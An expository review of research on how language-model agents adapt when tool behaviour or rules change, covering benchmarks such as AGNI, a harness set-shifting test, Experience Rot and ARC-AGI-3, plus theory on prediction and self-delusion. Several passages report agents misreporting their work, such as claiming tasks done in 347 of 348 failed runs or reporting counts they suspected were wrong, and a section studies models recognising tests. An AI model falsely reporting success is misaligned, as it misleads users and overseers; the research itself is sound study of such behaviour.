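An experimenter could separate the rule from the goal by announcing halfway through the task that failed matches now earn points. A model trying to earn points should then start mismatching cards on purpose, while one that has only learned to change its answer after the word "failed" would keep looking for correct matches.

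The tasks are also famous, so models' training data probably includes descriptions of them. Binz and Schulz raised this concern about the written puzzles they gave GPT-3, many of which came from well-known experiments. They also noted that success on standard psychological tasks may reflect easy tasks rather than a capable model. Li and colleagues disguised the cards as treasure chests, and Zeng and Wang used invented words. These changes make it harder for a model to recall a specific answer, but it could still recognise the task's structure and recall that the rule tends to change.

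The main limitation of these tasks is that they require only one action at a time. In card sorting, the next card doesn't depend on the previous answer, so there is no sequence of actions to relearn. With a single step, it also makes little difference whether the change is described as new rewards or as new results of the actions. A model can pass by learning which answer is currently rewarded, without working out what a change near the goal means for an earlier choice. People did badly at this in the experiment by Musial and colleagues. A two-step task in which the spaceships swapped destinations halfway through would test this better, as long as their names didn't reveal where they were going.

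## Language-model agents whose tools and surroundings change

Card sorting requires one answer at a time, but a language-model agent works through a task in many steps. It types commands or calls tools, reads the results and decides what to do next, so a change in its surroundings can spoil a plan it has partly carried out. Most experiments on such changes date from 2026, when models improved so quickly that a score from February is weak evidence about a model released in November.

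### Breaking one assumption

The read-only directory comes from AGNI (short for Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), an automated pipeline that Singh and colleagues published in September 2026. If an experimenter changes something at random, the agent may never run into the change, or the task may become impossible. AGNI looks for something that a successful run relied on and breaks that:

1. A model attempts the original task eight times. AGNI keeps the task only if at least one attempt succeeds.
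2. A model reads these attempts and lists what they took for granted, such as a writable directory or a command that behaves as usual.
3. A model proposes a change that would break one of these assumptions. It then builds the changed environment and writes a solution that should work there.
4. The task's grading program checks that the new solution passes and that the original reference solution now fails. The instructions and the standard for success stay the same.
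5. A model attempts the changed task eight times. AGNI keeps the change only if at least one attempt succeeds, every success involves a real adaptation, and no attempt tries to cheat the grader.

In one task, the agent has to start a server in the background. Agents usually do this with the command nohup, but AGNI adds a script that intercepts nohup and blocks the launch. Starting the server without nohup still works. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini read the error log, dropped nohup and finished the task. In another, it kept trying commands that included nohup and never got the server working.

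In another task, the agent counts the log-file lines that contain words such as "ERROR". AGNI stored the files in a different text encoding, which puts an extra byte between the letters, so an ordinary search finds nothing. The search returns a plausible but wrong count of zero, without an error message like the one from the blocked server. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini inspected the raw bytes and decoded the files. In a run of GPT-5.5, a stronger model, the agent noted that the zeros looked suspicious, but it repeated the search and reported them anyway.

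The read-only directory is a change in dynamics, because the same command now has a different effect. The log files are closer to a change in appearance, since the search command works as before. AGNI's averages mix both kinds of change. The changes are also in place before the agent types its first command, so any habit the agent has to overcome at the start comes from its weights.

### How much success the changes cost

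Besides the adaptation gap, Singh and colleagues define two measures based on P<sub>disc</sub>, the success rate in the disclosed variant, where the instructions state the change:

disclosure gain = P<sub>disc</sub> − P<sub>novel</sub>

recovery fraction = disclosure gain / adaptation gap.

Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time in the original environment, 60% in the changed one, and 81% in the changed one when told about the change. The adaptation gap is 30 points and the disclosure gain is 21 points, so disclosure recovers 70% of the loss.

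Seven models were tested on pairs of original and changed tasks from three collections, with five attempts per task. The table gives success rates in percent, before and after the change.

| Model | Endless Terminals (140 pairs) | TB-Lite (118 pairs) | Terminal-Bench 2 (87 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
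| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |
| Average | 84.1 → 53.4 | 63.6 → 37.6 | 56.2 → 39.8 |

Every model did worse after the changes, but performance on the original tasks did not reliably predict how much worse. On the first collection, GPT-5.4-mini scored slightly higher than Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash before the changes and more than 12 points lower than both afterward.

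The adaptation gap can make a weak model look adaptable because the model has few successes to lose. On Terminal-Bench 2, Mistral-Large-3 has a gap of about 14 points, compared with 29 for GPT-5.4-mini, but it lost two thirds of its successes, while GPT-5.4-mini lost about two fifths. Dividing the gap by the original success rate gives a fairer comparison.

The comparison probably favours GPT-5.5, because GPT-5.5 did all the modelling work inside AGNI, and AGNI discarded any change that made GPT-5.5 fail in all eight attempts. AGNI also targets assumptions taken from GPT-5.5's own runs, which could bias the comparison against GPT-5.5 if other models never rely on those assumptions. However, Singh and colleagues found that agents encountered the changed part of the environment in at least 90% of attempts on each collection and rarely succeeded by going around it.

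### Noticing a change and acting on it

On the first collection, telling agents what had changed recovered an average of 71.7% of the gap, with individual models ranging from 59.2% to 82.1%. Most of the loss therefore came from having to discover the change during the task, though some remained even when agents knew what was different.

Discovering a change involves more than noticing that something is wrong. Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 read each attempt and label how far the agent got:

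| Stage reached | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the change | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed the cause | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised its strategy | 77.5% | 47.1% |
| Completed the task | 74.5% | 35.5% |

The two models recognised changes equally often. After that, GPT-5.5 nearly always went on to revise its strategy, while Grok-4.20 did so only about 60% of the time. A rough calculation suggests that this accounts for most of the difference in how much they lost. If each model had succeeded at its usual rate whenever it revised its strategy, and failed otherwise, GPT-5.5 would have completed 75% of the changed tasks and Grok-4.20 34%. Both figures are within two points of the real ones. (GPT-5.5 was labelling its own attempts as well as its rival's, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.)

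The models that adapted poorly also repeated failed approaches more often and stopped sooner. They averaged less than one extra turn on changed tasks, while the three best models averaged between 1.4 and 2.2. An agent that recognises a problem and then repeats the failed command looks a lot like Hershberger's chicks, though it may have no better idea of what to try.

Reasoning effort also affects performance. GPT-5.4-mini completed 41.5% of the changed tasks at low effort and 61.9% at high effort. More reasoning also helped GPT-OSS-120B, but Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort. The 20-point difference between GPT-5.4-mini's settings is larger than many of the differences between models, so reporting only a model's name leaves out important information.

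### Training on changed environments

Ordinary training on terminal tasks can widen the gap. Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning on 8,000 tasks. One version of the training set used only the original environments. In the other two, half the tasks were AGNI's changed tasks. In the "paired" version, the model saw the same tasks with and without the change.

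| Training | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 |
| Original environments only | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 |
| Half changed, unpaired | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 |
| Half changed, paired | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 |

Training on changed environments more than doubled success on changed tasks compared with ordinary training, without lowering success on the original ones. The gap in success between original and changed tasks ended up about where it started, so measuring only the gap would have missed this improvement.

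The researchers then had the model label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Paired training with these labels raised success on changed tasks to 37.9%. Rewarding particular patterns of labels added at most one percentage point, and one such reward reduced success to 25.1%.

AGNI produced the changes used in both training and testing, so the model may partly have learned what AGNI tends to break. On the harder TB-Lite tasks, which came from a different collection, paired training raised the success rate after a change only from 2.7% to 5.0%.

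Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, offer a likely explanation for why ordinary training helps so little. They trained small language models from scratch on text puzzles. In a typical puzzle, a key opens a chest on four out of five tries. In 5% of chests the lock has changed, so the key never works and the player needs a hammer. A failed try looks the same whether or not the lock has changed. The chance that it has changed is 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. The best strategy is to try the key twice and pick up the hammer if both tries fail.

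Before reinforcement learning, the models chose the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two, much like the simulated player whose games they had learned from. Reinforcement learning changed these figures to 10% and 77%, so the models became less likely to switch after one failure and more likely to switch after two, even though using the key had earned most of the rewards.

By contrast, when timely switches made up 1 in 232 decisions or fewer in the original games, none of 90 training runs learned to switch, and training made the models even less likely to pick up the hammer. The models almost never picked it up at the right moment, so there was almost nothing to reward. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch.

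Ordinary terminal tasks may likewise give a model few chances to be rewarded for abandoning its first plan. Two models trained for the same reward can therefore behave in opposite ways when a familiar action stops working. When switching was fairly rare, even runs with identical settings sometimes produced models that behaved in opposite ways.

### When a tool stops working during a session

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, July 2026) adapts card sorting to agents working inside a harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its context. Ye changed the rules after the agents had built up a record of success.

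Each agent handled 90 turns of meeting requests. It had three groups of five tools for finding a free time, and all 15 did the same job. Only one group worked at a time, and calls to the others failed. Group A worked for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. Ye then saved the session and continued it in three copies. Group A worked again in one copy, group C worked for the first time in another, and group B kept working in the third as a control. After turn 65, Ye split each of the two copies with a change into three again. Because the copies shared a history, Ye could compare what an agent did after a change with what it did without one.

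Ye's main score is set-shifting accuracy. For each period after the first change, it takes the share of the agent's calls that went to the working group, and then multiplies the shares together:

Φ = s<sub>1</sub> × s<sub>2</sub> × … × s<sub>K</sub>.

Suppose an agent calls the working group and one other group on every turn. It can complete every request, but its share is one half in each period, so its accuracy is 0.25 after two periods and 0.125 after three. GPT-5.5 behaved roughly like this:

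| What happened after turn 40 | GPT-5.5: accuracy | GPT-5.5: turns completed | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: accuracy | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: turns completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B kept working | 0.28 | 98% | 0.82 | 94% |
| A worked again | 0.27 | 100% | 0.41 | 75% |
| C worked for the first time | 0.14 | 87% | 0.38 | 66% |

GPT-5.5's accuracy was only 0.28 in the control, where the tools hadn't changed since turn 15, because it made extra calls, though it completed nearly everything. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had higher accuracy in every row but completed fewer turns. It tended to stick with one group from early on, and in one run it used group A from the start and ignored both changes. When its calls failed on turn 41 of that run, its reasoning consisted of "All failed." and a meeting time taken from a time-zone tool. It still drafted the invitation and finished with "Done."

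The completion rate has the opposite weakness, because an agent that called all three groups on every turn would complete every request without detecting a change. GPT-5.5 kept to one fixed combination of groups in only 9% of the periods, so it was more flexible than that. But its completion rate alone doesn't show that it was tracking which tools worked, so a tester needs both measures.

A short addition to the prompt instructed the agents to keep using the tool that had last succeeded, switch groups as soon as it failed, and avoid mixing groups. This raised GPT-5.5's average accuracy from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74, but two weaker models, MiMo-v2.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, barely improved. So GPT-5.5 already had the ability to follow the working group. However, the added instruction is close to a stricter version of the crude rule "change buttons after two setbacks",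 so the 0.86 mostly measures how well GPT-5.5 follows an instruction.

GPT-5.5's extra calls also depended on how it understood the tools. In a version with five groups of cloud-storage tools, GPT-5.5 called all five groups per turn when Ye described them as parts of one service, but only about one when Ye described them as competing providers.

### When nothing seems to fail

Ye's agents could see that a call had failed. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment without that clue. The agents used a calendar, a task list and a mail program, each with two versions that differed in one detail. For instance, the agent must list invitees under "attendees" in one version of the calendar and under "guests" in the other. If it uses the wrong word, the calendar accepts the request but stores a meeting with no participants.

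Before the final task, some agents had completed a similar task on the same version, some had completed one on the other version, and some had no experience. All could search the current documentation and look up what the program had stored.

| Documentation | No experience | Current experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |
| Gives a value's range but not its meaning | 63% | 100% | 23% |

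Agents with outdated experience did much worse than beginners given the same task and tools. The beginners' results show that the models were able to do the task. The experienced agents' habit came from their context, and they failed more often when they had done more earlier tasks, much as long practice made the rats slower to adjust.

Repeating a call that just worked is usually sensible, and nothing in the program's reply suggested a problem. Repeating it is harder to justify when the tool's current definition, which the agent receives with the request, lists "guests". Agents with outdated experience often wrote "attendees" anyway and succeeded only 49% of the time. Experienced agents searched the documentation before acting in at most 6% of runs, whether or not their experience was still valid. When the documentation was complete, they told the user the task was done in 347 of 348 failed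 runs.

When the documentation was incomplete, every agent with outdated experience got its first request wrong, so the 23% that succeeded must have corrected the mistake afterwards. Xu and colleagues found that checking the stored result solved the problem but took more than twice as many model calls. Announcing an update barely helped. They tested six models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, but none of the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

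### Finding hidden rules by experiment

In some environments, the agent has to run experiments to learn even the initial rules. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, October 2026) contains 256 such tests. In each, the agent reads a series of cases described by several numbers and picks one of four responses, from mild to strong. A hidden rule determines which numbers matter and whether a high value calls for a stronger or a weaker response. The agent can make up its own cases and see how well each response would do. Partway through, without notice, one relevant number stops mattering, another starts to matter, and a third reverses its effect.

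On a scale where random choice earns 0 and perfect choice earns 100, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67.3, GPT-6 Sol 61.9 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 52.9. The other five models scored below 40. Six of the eight had learned enough before the rule changed for a drop in score to be possible. Their scores fell by an average of 26.9 points right after the change, and at the end they were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level.

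Wang and colleagues also varied the conditions to find out what was holding the models back:

| Condition | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| The rule never changes | +6.2 |
| Past cases stay in the agent's context | +9.4 |
| The agent must run more experiments | −2.0 |

By default, the agents' context included their past scores but not the past cases or their choices, so some of what looks like poor adaptation results from missing evidence. Forcing the agents to experiment more didn't help, probably because they chose uninformative experiments.

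The researchers also asked the agents to describe the rule before and after the change. In 36.3% of the tests they analysed for this, the two descriptions were identical. Agents were better at noticing that a different number now mattered than that a familiar one had reversed its effect. They identified only the replacement in 17.7% of tests and only the reversal in 4.1%. The reversal is the part that most resembles the button swap. But each case stands alone, so, as in card sorting, the agent never has to rebuild a sequence of actions.

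Knowing a rule doesn't guarantee that an agent will use it. *OpenSocialJax* (October 2026) tested groups of agents in multiplayer environments with hidden recipes. In the first two trials, the groups discovered nearly all the recipes they would ever find, but they didn't always use them.

### A grid where everything changes

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, February 2026) describes a grid puzzle that involves long sequences of actions. The agent must collect three keys and leave through a door. It sees only the squares around it, and sometimes sees them incorrectly. Conditions such as the reliability of movement can change every 25 steps. Every 50 steps the game may move the agent to another square, and after 100 steps the agent's actions become less reliable or more costly. Each model played 50 games per grid size.

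| Model | 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 | 10 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 0% | 0% |

It is hard to tell how much of this is related to changing rules. The main experiment had no matching games without the disturbances, so the adaptation gap can't be calculated. Many wins also came too early for the changes to matter. On the smallest grid, GPT-5 mini's winning games lasted 23 steps on average, and the first shift was due at step 25. For the four better models, the average length of winning games ranged from 23 to 85 steps across models and grids, so many probably ended before the change at step 100.

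The researchers did vary disturbances one at a time, but they ran only five games per setting, so each game changes a result by 20 percentage points. GPT-5.2 won nearly all of its games when the game moved it every ten steps, perhaps because being moved let it see more of the grid. The prompt also warned the agents that the world might change, which makes the test easier than one with no warning.

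### Learning unfamiliar games

A model may already know the rules of a familiar game from its training data. For *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) avoided this by writing 20 text games whose rules are new or contradict common sense. In one, a player earns a promotion by stealing a colleague's lunch, and hard work achieves nothing. The agents played each game five or ten times and could use what they had learned in earlier attempts.

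In these tests, published in October, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score, 61.0 out of 100, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 56.1. GPT-5 Mini came last with 22.3. Between 21 and 30 students also played each game. The best student in each game reached a higher peak score than Opus 5.5 (84.3 against 80.1) but had a lower average (53.5). The students tried more varied strategies, while the agents more often repeated one that had partly worked.

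The agents' improvement depended on their context. The corridor system is similar, since it goes back to pressing A once someone erases its context. Claude Opus 5's scores rose by 11.4 points between the first and last attempts when the researchers gave it the full record of its earlier attempts, but fell by 5.1 points when they wiped the record after each attempt.

In half of the games, the characters, objects or layout changed between attempts while the underlying rule stayed the same. Li, Qiu and colleagues compared these with versions in which nothing changed:

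| Model | Points gained per attempt, nothing changes | Points gained per attempt, surroundings change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.90 | 2.23 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.49 | 2.34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 3.16 | 3.57 |

Agents that learned slowly in changing surroundings sometimes chose the menu position that had worked before, even though the menu now listed different things. In one run, Opus 5 worked out a rule from earlier bosses and applied it to new ones. Learning a position would fail the button swap and learning a rule might pass it, but both look the same until the surroundings change. The rules of these games never changed, so the games don't show whether an agent can give up a rule it has learned.

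ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, leaves even the goal unstated. It consists of 135 turn-based visual games without instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win, and the score also depends on how few actions it needs. In the spring, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 0.18%, according to the blogger ddxgz, in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap between frontier models*. ARC Prize's *Results* list what happened next:

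| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 21 September | Grok 4.7 | 10.05% |
| 17 October | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.81% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

These scores depend heavily on how much of its earlier work a model can keep. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% in a harness that preserved its reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, has defended using general settings that are open to every customer. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different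 settings, but considers this acceptable if the settings and the cost are clearly reported, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, from August.

With the better harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels. It kept notes in a compact code of its own, recording object positions, what the controls did and the next steps of its plan. This is strong evidence that a frozen model can build a usable world model of an unfamiliar environment from its context. It is less direct evidence about adapting to changed rules, because a player in ARC-AGI-3 starts with no habit to overcome. The player also has to guess the goal, whereas the button swap changes only how to reach a known goal.

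GPT-5.5 was the strongest model in AGNI and in Ye's main experiment, but it could do almost nothing in ARC-AGI-3. Within five months of GPT-5.5's release, GPT-6 had nearly perfect scores there. The gaps that Singh and colleagues measured are good evidence about the models they tested, but the leading models of November 2026 may well have smaller gaps.

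## Pattern completion and other explanations of successful adaptation

Some language models now adapt very well to changed rules. A system that switches to button B may be trying to reach the right end of the corridor, but it may also be continuing a familiar kind of text, recognising a well-known experiment, obeying feedback that reveals the answer, or predicting what an expert would do. More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and a single button swap can't show which ones are.

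### Text about people who adapt

A model could change its actions after a rule change simply by completing a familiar pattern. For example, its context might contain "I pressed A and moved left. I pressed A again and moved left again." In the debugging sessions and forum threads that language models learn from, the next sentence would probably describe trying something else, and the model could press B for that reason alone.

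Pattern completion is hard to test because it could explain a model that keeps pressing A as easily as one that switches, since many stories also reward people who refuse to give up. To test it, one has to specify which features of the text cause the switch. If the tone causes it, a model should also switch when the record describes every rightward move as a disappointment, even though A still works.

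Pattern completion can also involve goals. To predict how a character will respond to an obstacle that no earlier text describes, a model needs some information about what the character wants and what the available actions do.

### Recognising the experiment

Card sorting and reversal tasks are well known, so a model may recognise them and recall that the rule is about to change. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, measured how much recognition can matter in another famous experiment, Solomon Asch's study of conformity. In Asch's study, participants judge which line matches another in length after several actors have given the same wrong answer. About a third of people go along with the group.

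Bose gave models a text version of the Asch experiment with five scripted participants. When the prompt called it a routine group task, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B never conformed. When the prompt named the Asch experiment, the model conformed on 83.3% of the trials that counted. In some of these responses, it gave the correct answer and then overrode it to follow the group. Naming the experiment had a smaller effect, 39.2%, when invented strings of symbols replaced the lines. Two Llama models hardly ever conformed in either condition.

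So at least one model can reproduce an experiment's famous result when the prompt names the experiment. Bose points out that the name may also work as an instruction, since "conformity" describes the behavior to produce. A prompt that mentions "reversal learning" could have the same effect.

Recognition doesn't always have this effect. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) tested whether models reproduce the behaviour of participants in classic studies. Two models usually identified the Trust Game, an experiment in which people decide how much money to entrust to a stranger, but neither reproduced the human results. Rewriting the materials changed scores by at most 5.2 percentage points.

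A model may also recognise that it is in a test without knowing which one. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts as tests or real use. Given a random test transcript and a random real one, the models rated the test transcript as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that suspects a test might look harder for hidden changes than it would in real use. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Nayan and colleagues that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities that vary independently.

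Experimenters can write new tasks, but it is unclear how new they have to be. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) points out that a minor variation on a task from the training data may still count as contamination, and that people's results on cognitive tests also depend heavily on prior exposure and wording.

### Feedback that gives the answer away

The feedback in card sorting and in Zeng and Wang's task is so informative that a system can do well by following it, without any record of what its actions lead to.

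Other environments give less feedback. According to *Sensi* (2026), an agent in ARC-AGI-3 receives a new picture after each action, along with a score and a code that shows whether it has won, lost or not finished, but none of these identifies the right action. The corridor gives even less feedback after a swap, because a system stuck at the left wall gets no signal of success or failure.

### Predicting an expert

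The most serious alternative to goal pursuit is good prediction. Suppose researchers record an expert in many corridors and train a network to predict the expert's next press. In 2% of the corridors the buttons have swapped effects, and the expert has to discover which kind of corridor it is in. Each leftward move after pressing A is nine times as likely if the buttons are swapped, so after k such moves

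odds of a swap = (0.02 / 0.98) × 9<sup>k</sup>.

| What has happened | Probability of a swap | Better button |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.02 | A |
| A led left once | 0.16 | A |
| A led left twice | 0.62 | B |
| A led left twice, then B led right | 0.94 | B |

Both buttons are equally informative here, so the expert gains nothing by trying B early. It presses A until the second leftward move and then switches to B. A network that predicts the expert perfectly will press the same buttons in these corridors, and so will a system that wants to reach the right end and starts with the same expectations as the expert.

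Networks do come close to this kind of reasoning. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, argued that networks with memory, trained across many tasks, learn to behave as if they were updating probabilities by Bayes' rule. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, confirmed this on prediction and slot-machine tasks, and found that the networks' internal computations also resembled those of an ideal Bayesian agent. The network doesn't have to be told which task it is in. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) explains that training across the tasks is enough for it to learn their regularities.

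Such a network's ability to adapt depends on which possibilities its predictions allow for. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana et al., 2025) compares transformers with two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor covers only the tasks in its training data, while the generalising predictor covers every task that the same source could have produced.

In the corridor, a memorising predictor that has encountered only the normal and fully swapped versions can get stuck if the experimenter swaps the buttons in squares 1 and 2 alone. Suppose it slips from square 3 to square 2, and A then takes it to square 1. After these two leftward moves it switches to B, which takes it back to square 3. By then it assigns odds of about 134 to 1 to being in the fully swapped corridor, so it presses B again, which moves it left from square 3. It keeps moving between squares 2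 and 3 until a slip breaks the pattern. A generalising predictor that considers each square separately would avoid this.

Wurgaft and colleagues trained transformers to estimate the contents of urns, fit linear equations and classify items. With more training tasks, the transformers behaved less like the memorising predictor and more like the generalising one. With an intermediate number of tasks, they generalised at first but memorised after further training. A network could therefore adapt to an unfamiliar swap halfway through training and fail to do so at the end, even though its objective had not changed.

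Memorising is faster than generalising. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) calculated that the best memorising predictor comes close to its final performance after about 100 observations, while the best generalising predictor needs about 10,000 to match it. Very quick adaptation may therefore mean that the change was familiar, not that the system was especially determined to reach its goal.

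### When a predictor misleads itself

In the example above, the expert had to discover the swap. If the expert had already known about it and the records didn't include that knowledge, the predictor and the goal-seeker would behave differently.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on records of the expert's choices learns, correctly, that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. When the model has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random and treats the choice as if the expert had made it. It then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, and is wrong half of the time.

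They call this self-delusion. Let θ stand for the hidden fact, a for the action and o for what follows. A model that treats its own action as evidence updates its probabilities by

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The middle factor is the probability that an expert who knew θ would have chosen a. If the model chose a without knowing θ, this factor shouldn't be there, and the correct rule is

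P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a).

The notation do(a) marks the action as an intervention, meaning that the hidden fact did not influence it. An agent can learn from the results of its own actions but not from the fact that it chose them. Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions*, had made the same point with the example of a statistician who simulates data from her own model. She wouldn't add the simulated data to her evidence, because it reflects only what the model already contained.

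Suppose the recorded experts in the corridor knew whether the buttons had been swapped and pressed the correct button 80% or 95% of the time. The table shows the probability of a swap when the system treats its own presses as interventions and when it treats them as an expert's choices.

| Leftward moves after pressing A | Own presses as interventions | As choices of an 80% expert | As choices of a 95% expert |
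|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.09 | 0.005 |
| 5 | Over 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.0005 |

With the 80% expert, the system favours B only after the fifth leftward move. With the 95% expert, it becomes more confident in A every time A fails. Each leftward move is 9 to 1 evidence for a swap, but each press of A is 19 to 1 evidence against it, because an expert who knew about a swap would hardly ever have pressed A. This mistaken inference produces behaviour that looks like perseveration.

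Ortega and colleagues demonstrated the effect with five slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The simulated expert knew the best machine and chose it 60% of the time. A model that treated its own choices as evidence settled on the wrong machine in two of three 20-round runs. In one of those two, it chose the same bad machine 19 times, although 15 of the 20 rounds paid nothing. This follows from the formula, because choosing a machine and losing still doubled the odds that it, rather than any particular alternative, was the best one. When the model treated its choices as interventions, it found the best machine in all three runs.

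The problem largely disappears when observations reveal the hidden fact, such as when a sign on the wall shows which corridor it is. Training can also prevent it. Ortega and colleagues call one such method counterfactual teaching. The model acts for itself, and an expert then shows what the expert would have done in the same situation. Lee and colleagues trained their network similarly, to predict the best action from a record of someone else's steps. This training did not teach the network to treat those steps as the choices of someone who knew the answer.

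In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) describe a related problem, in which a model acts as if someone less competent will make its later moves. In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half of the time, and every other sequence loses. Among players who choose at random, a diamond start wins only a quarter of the time, because most of these players choose a heart later. Two thirds of the winners therefore started with a heart. A model trained on these players' games to predict a winner's first move will choose a heart two thirds of the time, even though it would correctly choose two more diamonds if it started with one.

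They proved that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions reduces this problem and eliminates self-delusion. In the card game, the probability of starting with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5, and approaches 1. Many current language models have had reinforcement learning on their own outputs, so results about pure predictors only partly apply to them. Centaur, which was better at predicting people's switches than at making its own, may be closer to a pure predictor, although self-delusion isn't the only possible explanation for its failure.

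### Learning to experiment by imitation

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that a model trained only on prediction can find a new route by experiment, at least in simple environments.

In Lampinen and colleagues' first experiment, five variables, A to E, influenced one another in a different way in each episode. The agent could set each variable once and watch the others, and then had to make a particular variable as large as possible. The researchers trained the agent to imitate an expert that experimented first and then used what it had found. D never influenced E during training, even indirectly, but in the hardest test, setting D was the best way to increase E.

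The agent earned close to the maximum reward, and its choices matched the best strategy more closely than they matched any of four simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value so far. In a version with ten variables, a cue showed which five mattered, and the agent learned to experiment only on those, even for combinations it had never seen.

The researchers then tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. Objects in the task differed in colour, shape and texture, but only one of these properties determined the reward, and the model could change objects to find out which. The prompt contained four worked examples, and one of the three properties was never the answer in any of them. Chinchilla still correctly handled a new episode in which that property was the answer, but only if the examples included explanations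 or reasoning. The researchers had also chosen the examples that worked best on other episodes.

This is strong evidence against a narrow version of pattern completion, in which a model can use only the causal links that its training data contained. It doesn't rule out a broader version, because "experiment first, then use the result" is also a pattern, and it appeared throughout the expert's records. These records probably also avoided the problem of self-delusion, since the expert started out ignorant and its experiments didn't reveal any hidden knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues don't suggest that passive learning is as good as learning by acting, and their environments were small, with no feedback loops between variables.

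Later work found that models can identify causes without experimenting as people do. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026), some language models matched adults at finding the complete causal rule but still showed signs of differing in which tests they ran and what evidence they selected. Developers can also train models to work out unfamiliar controls. *Game-TARS* (2025) describes a game-playing agent whose developers randomly hid the descriptions of its actions during training, so that it had to infer the actions' effects from examples. If such an agent later copes with relabelled buttons, it is using a skill it practised in training.

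### Controls

Experimenters can separate these explanations by changing something other than the two buttons' effects, or by changing the effects in a less familiar way.

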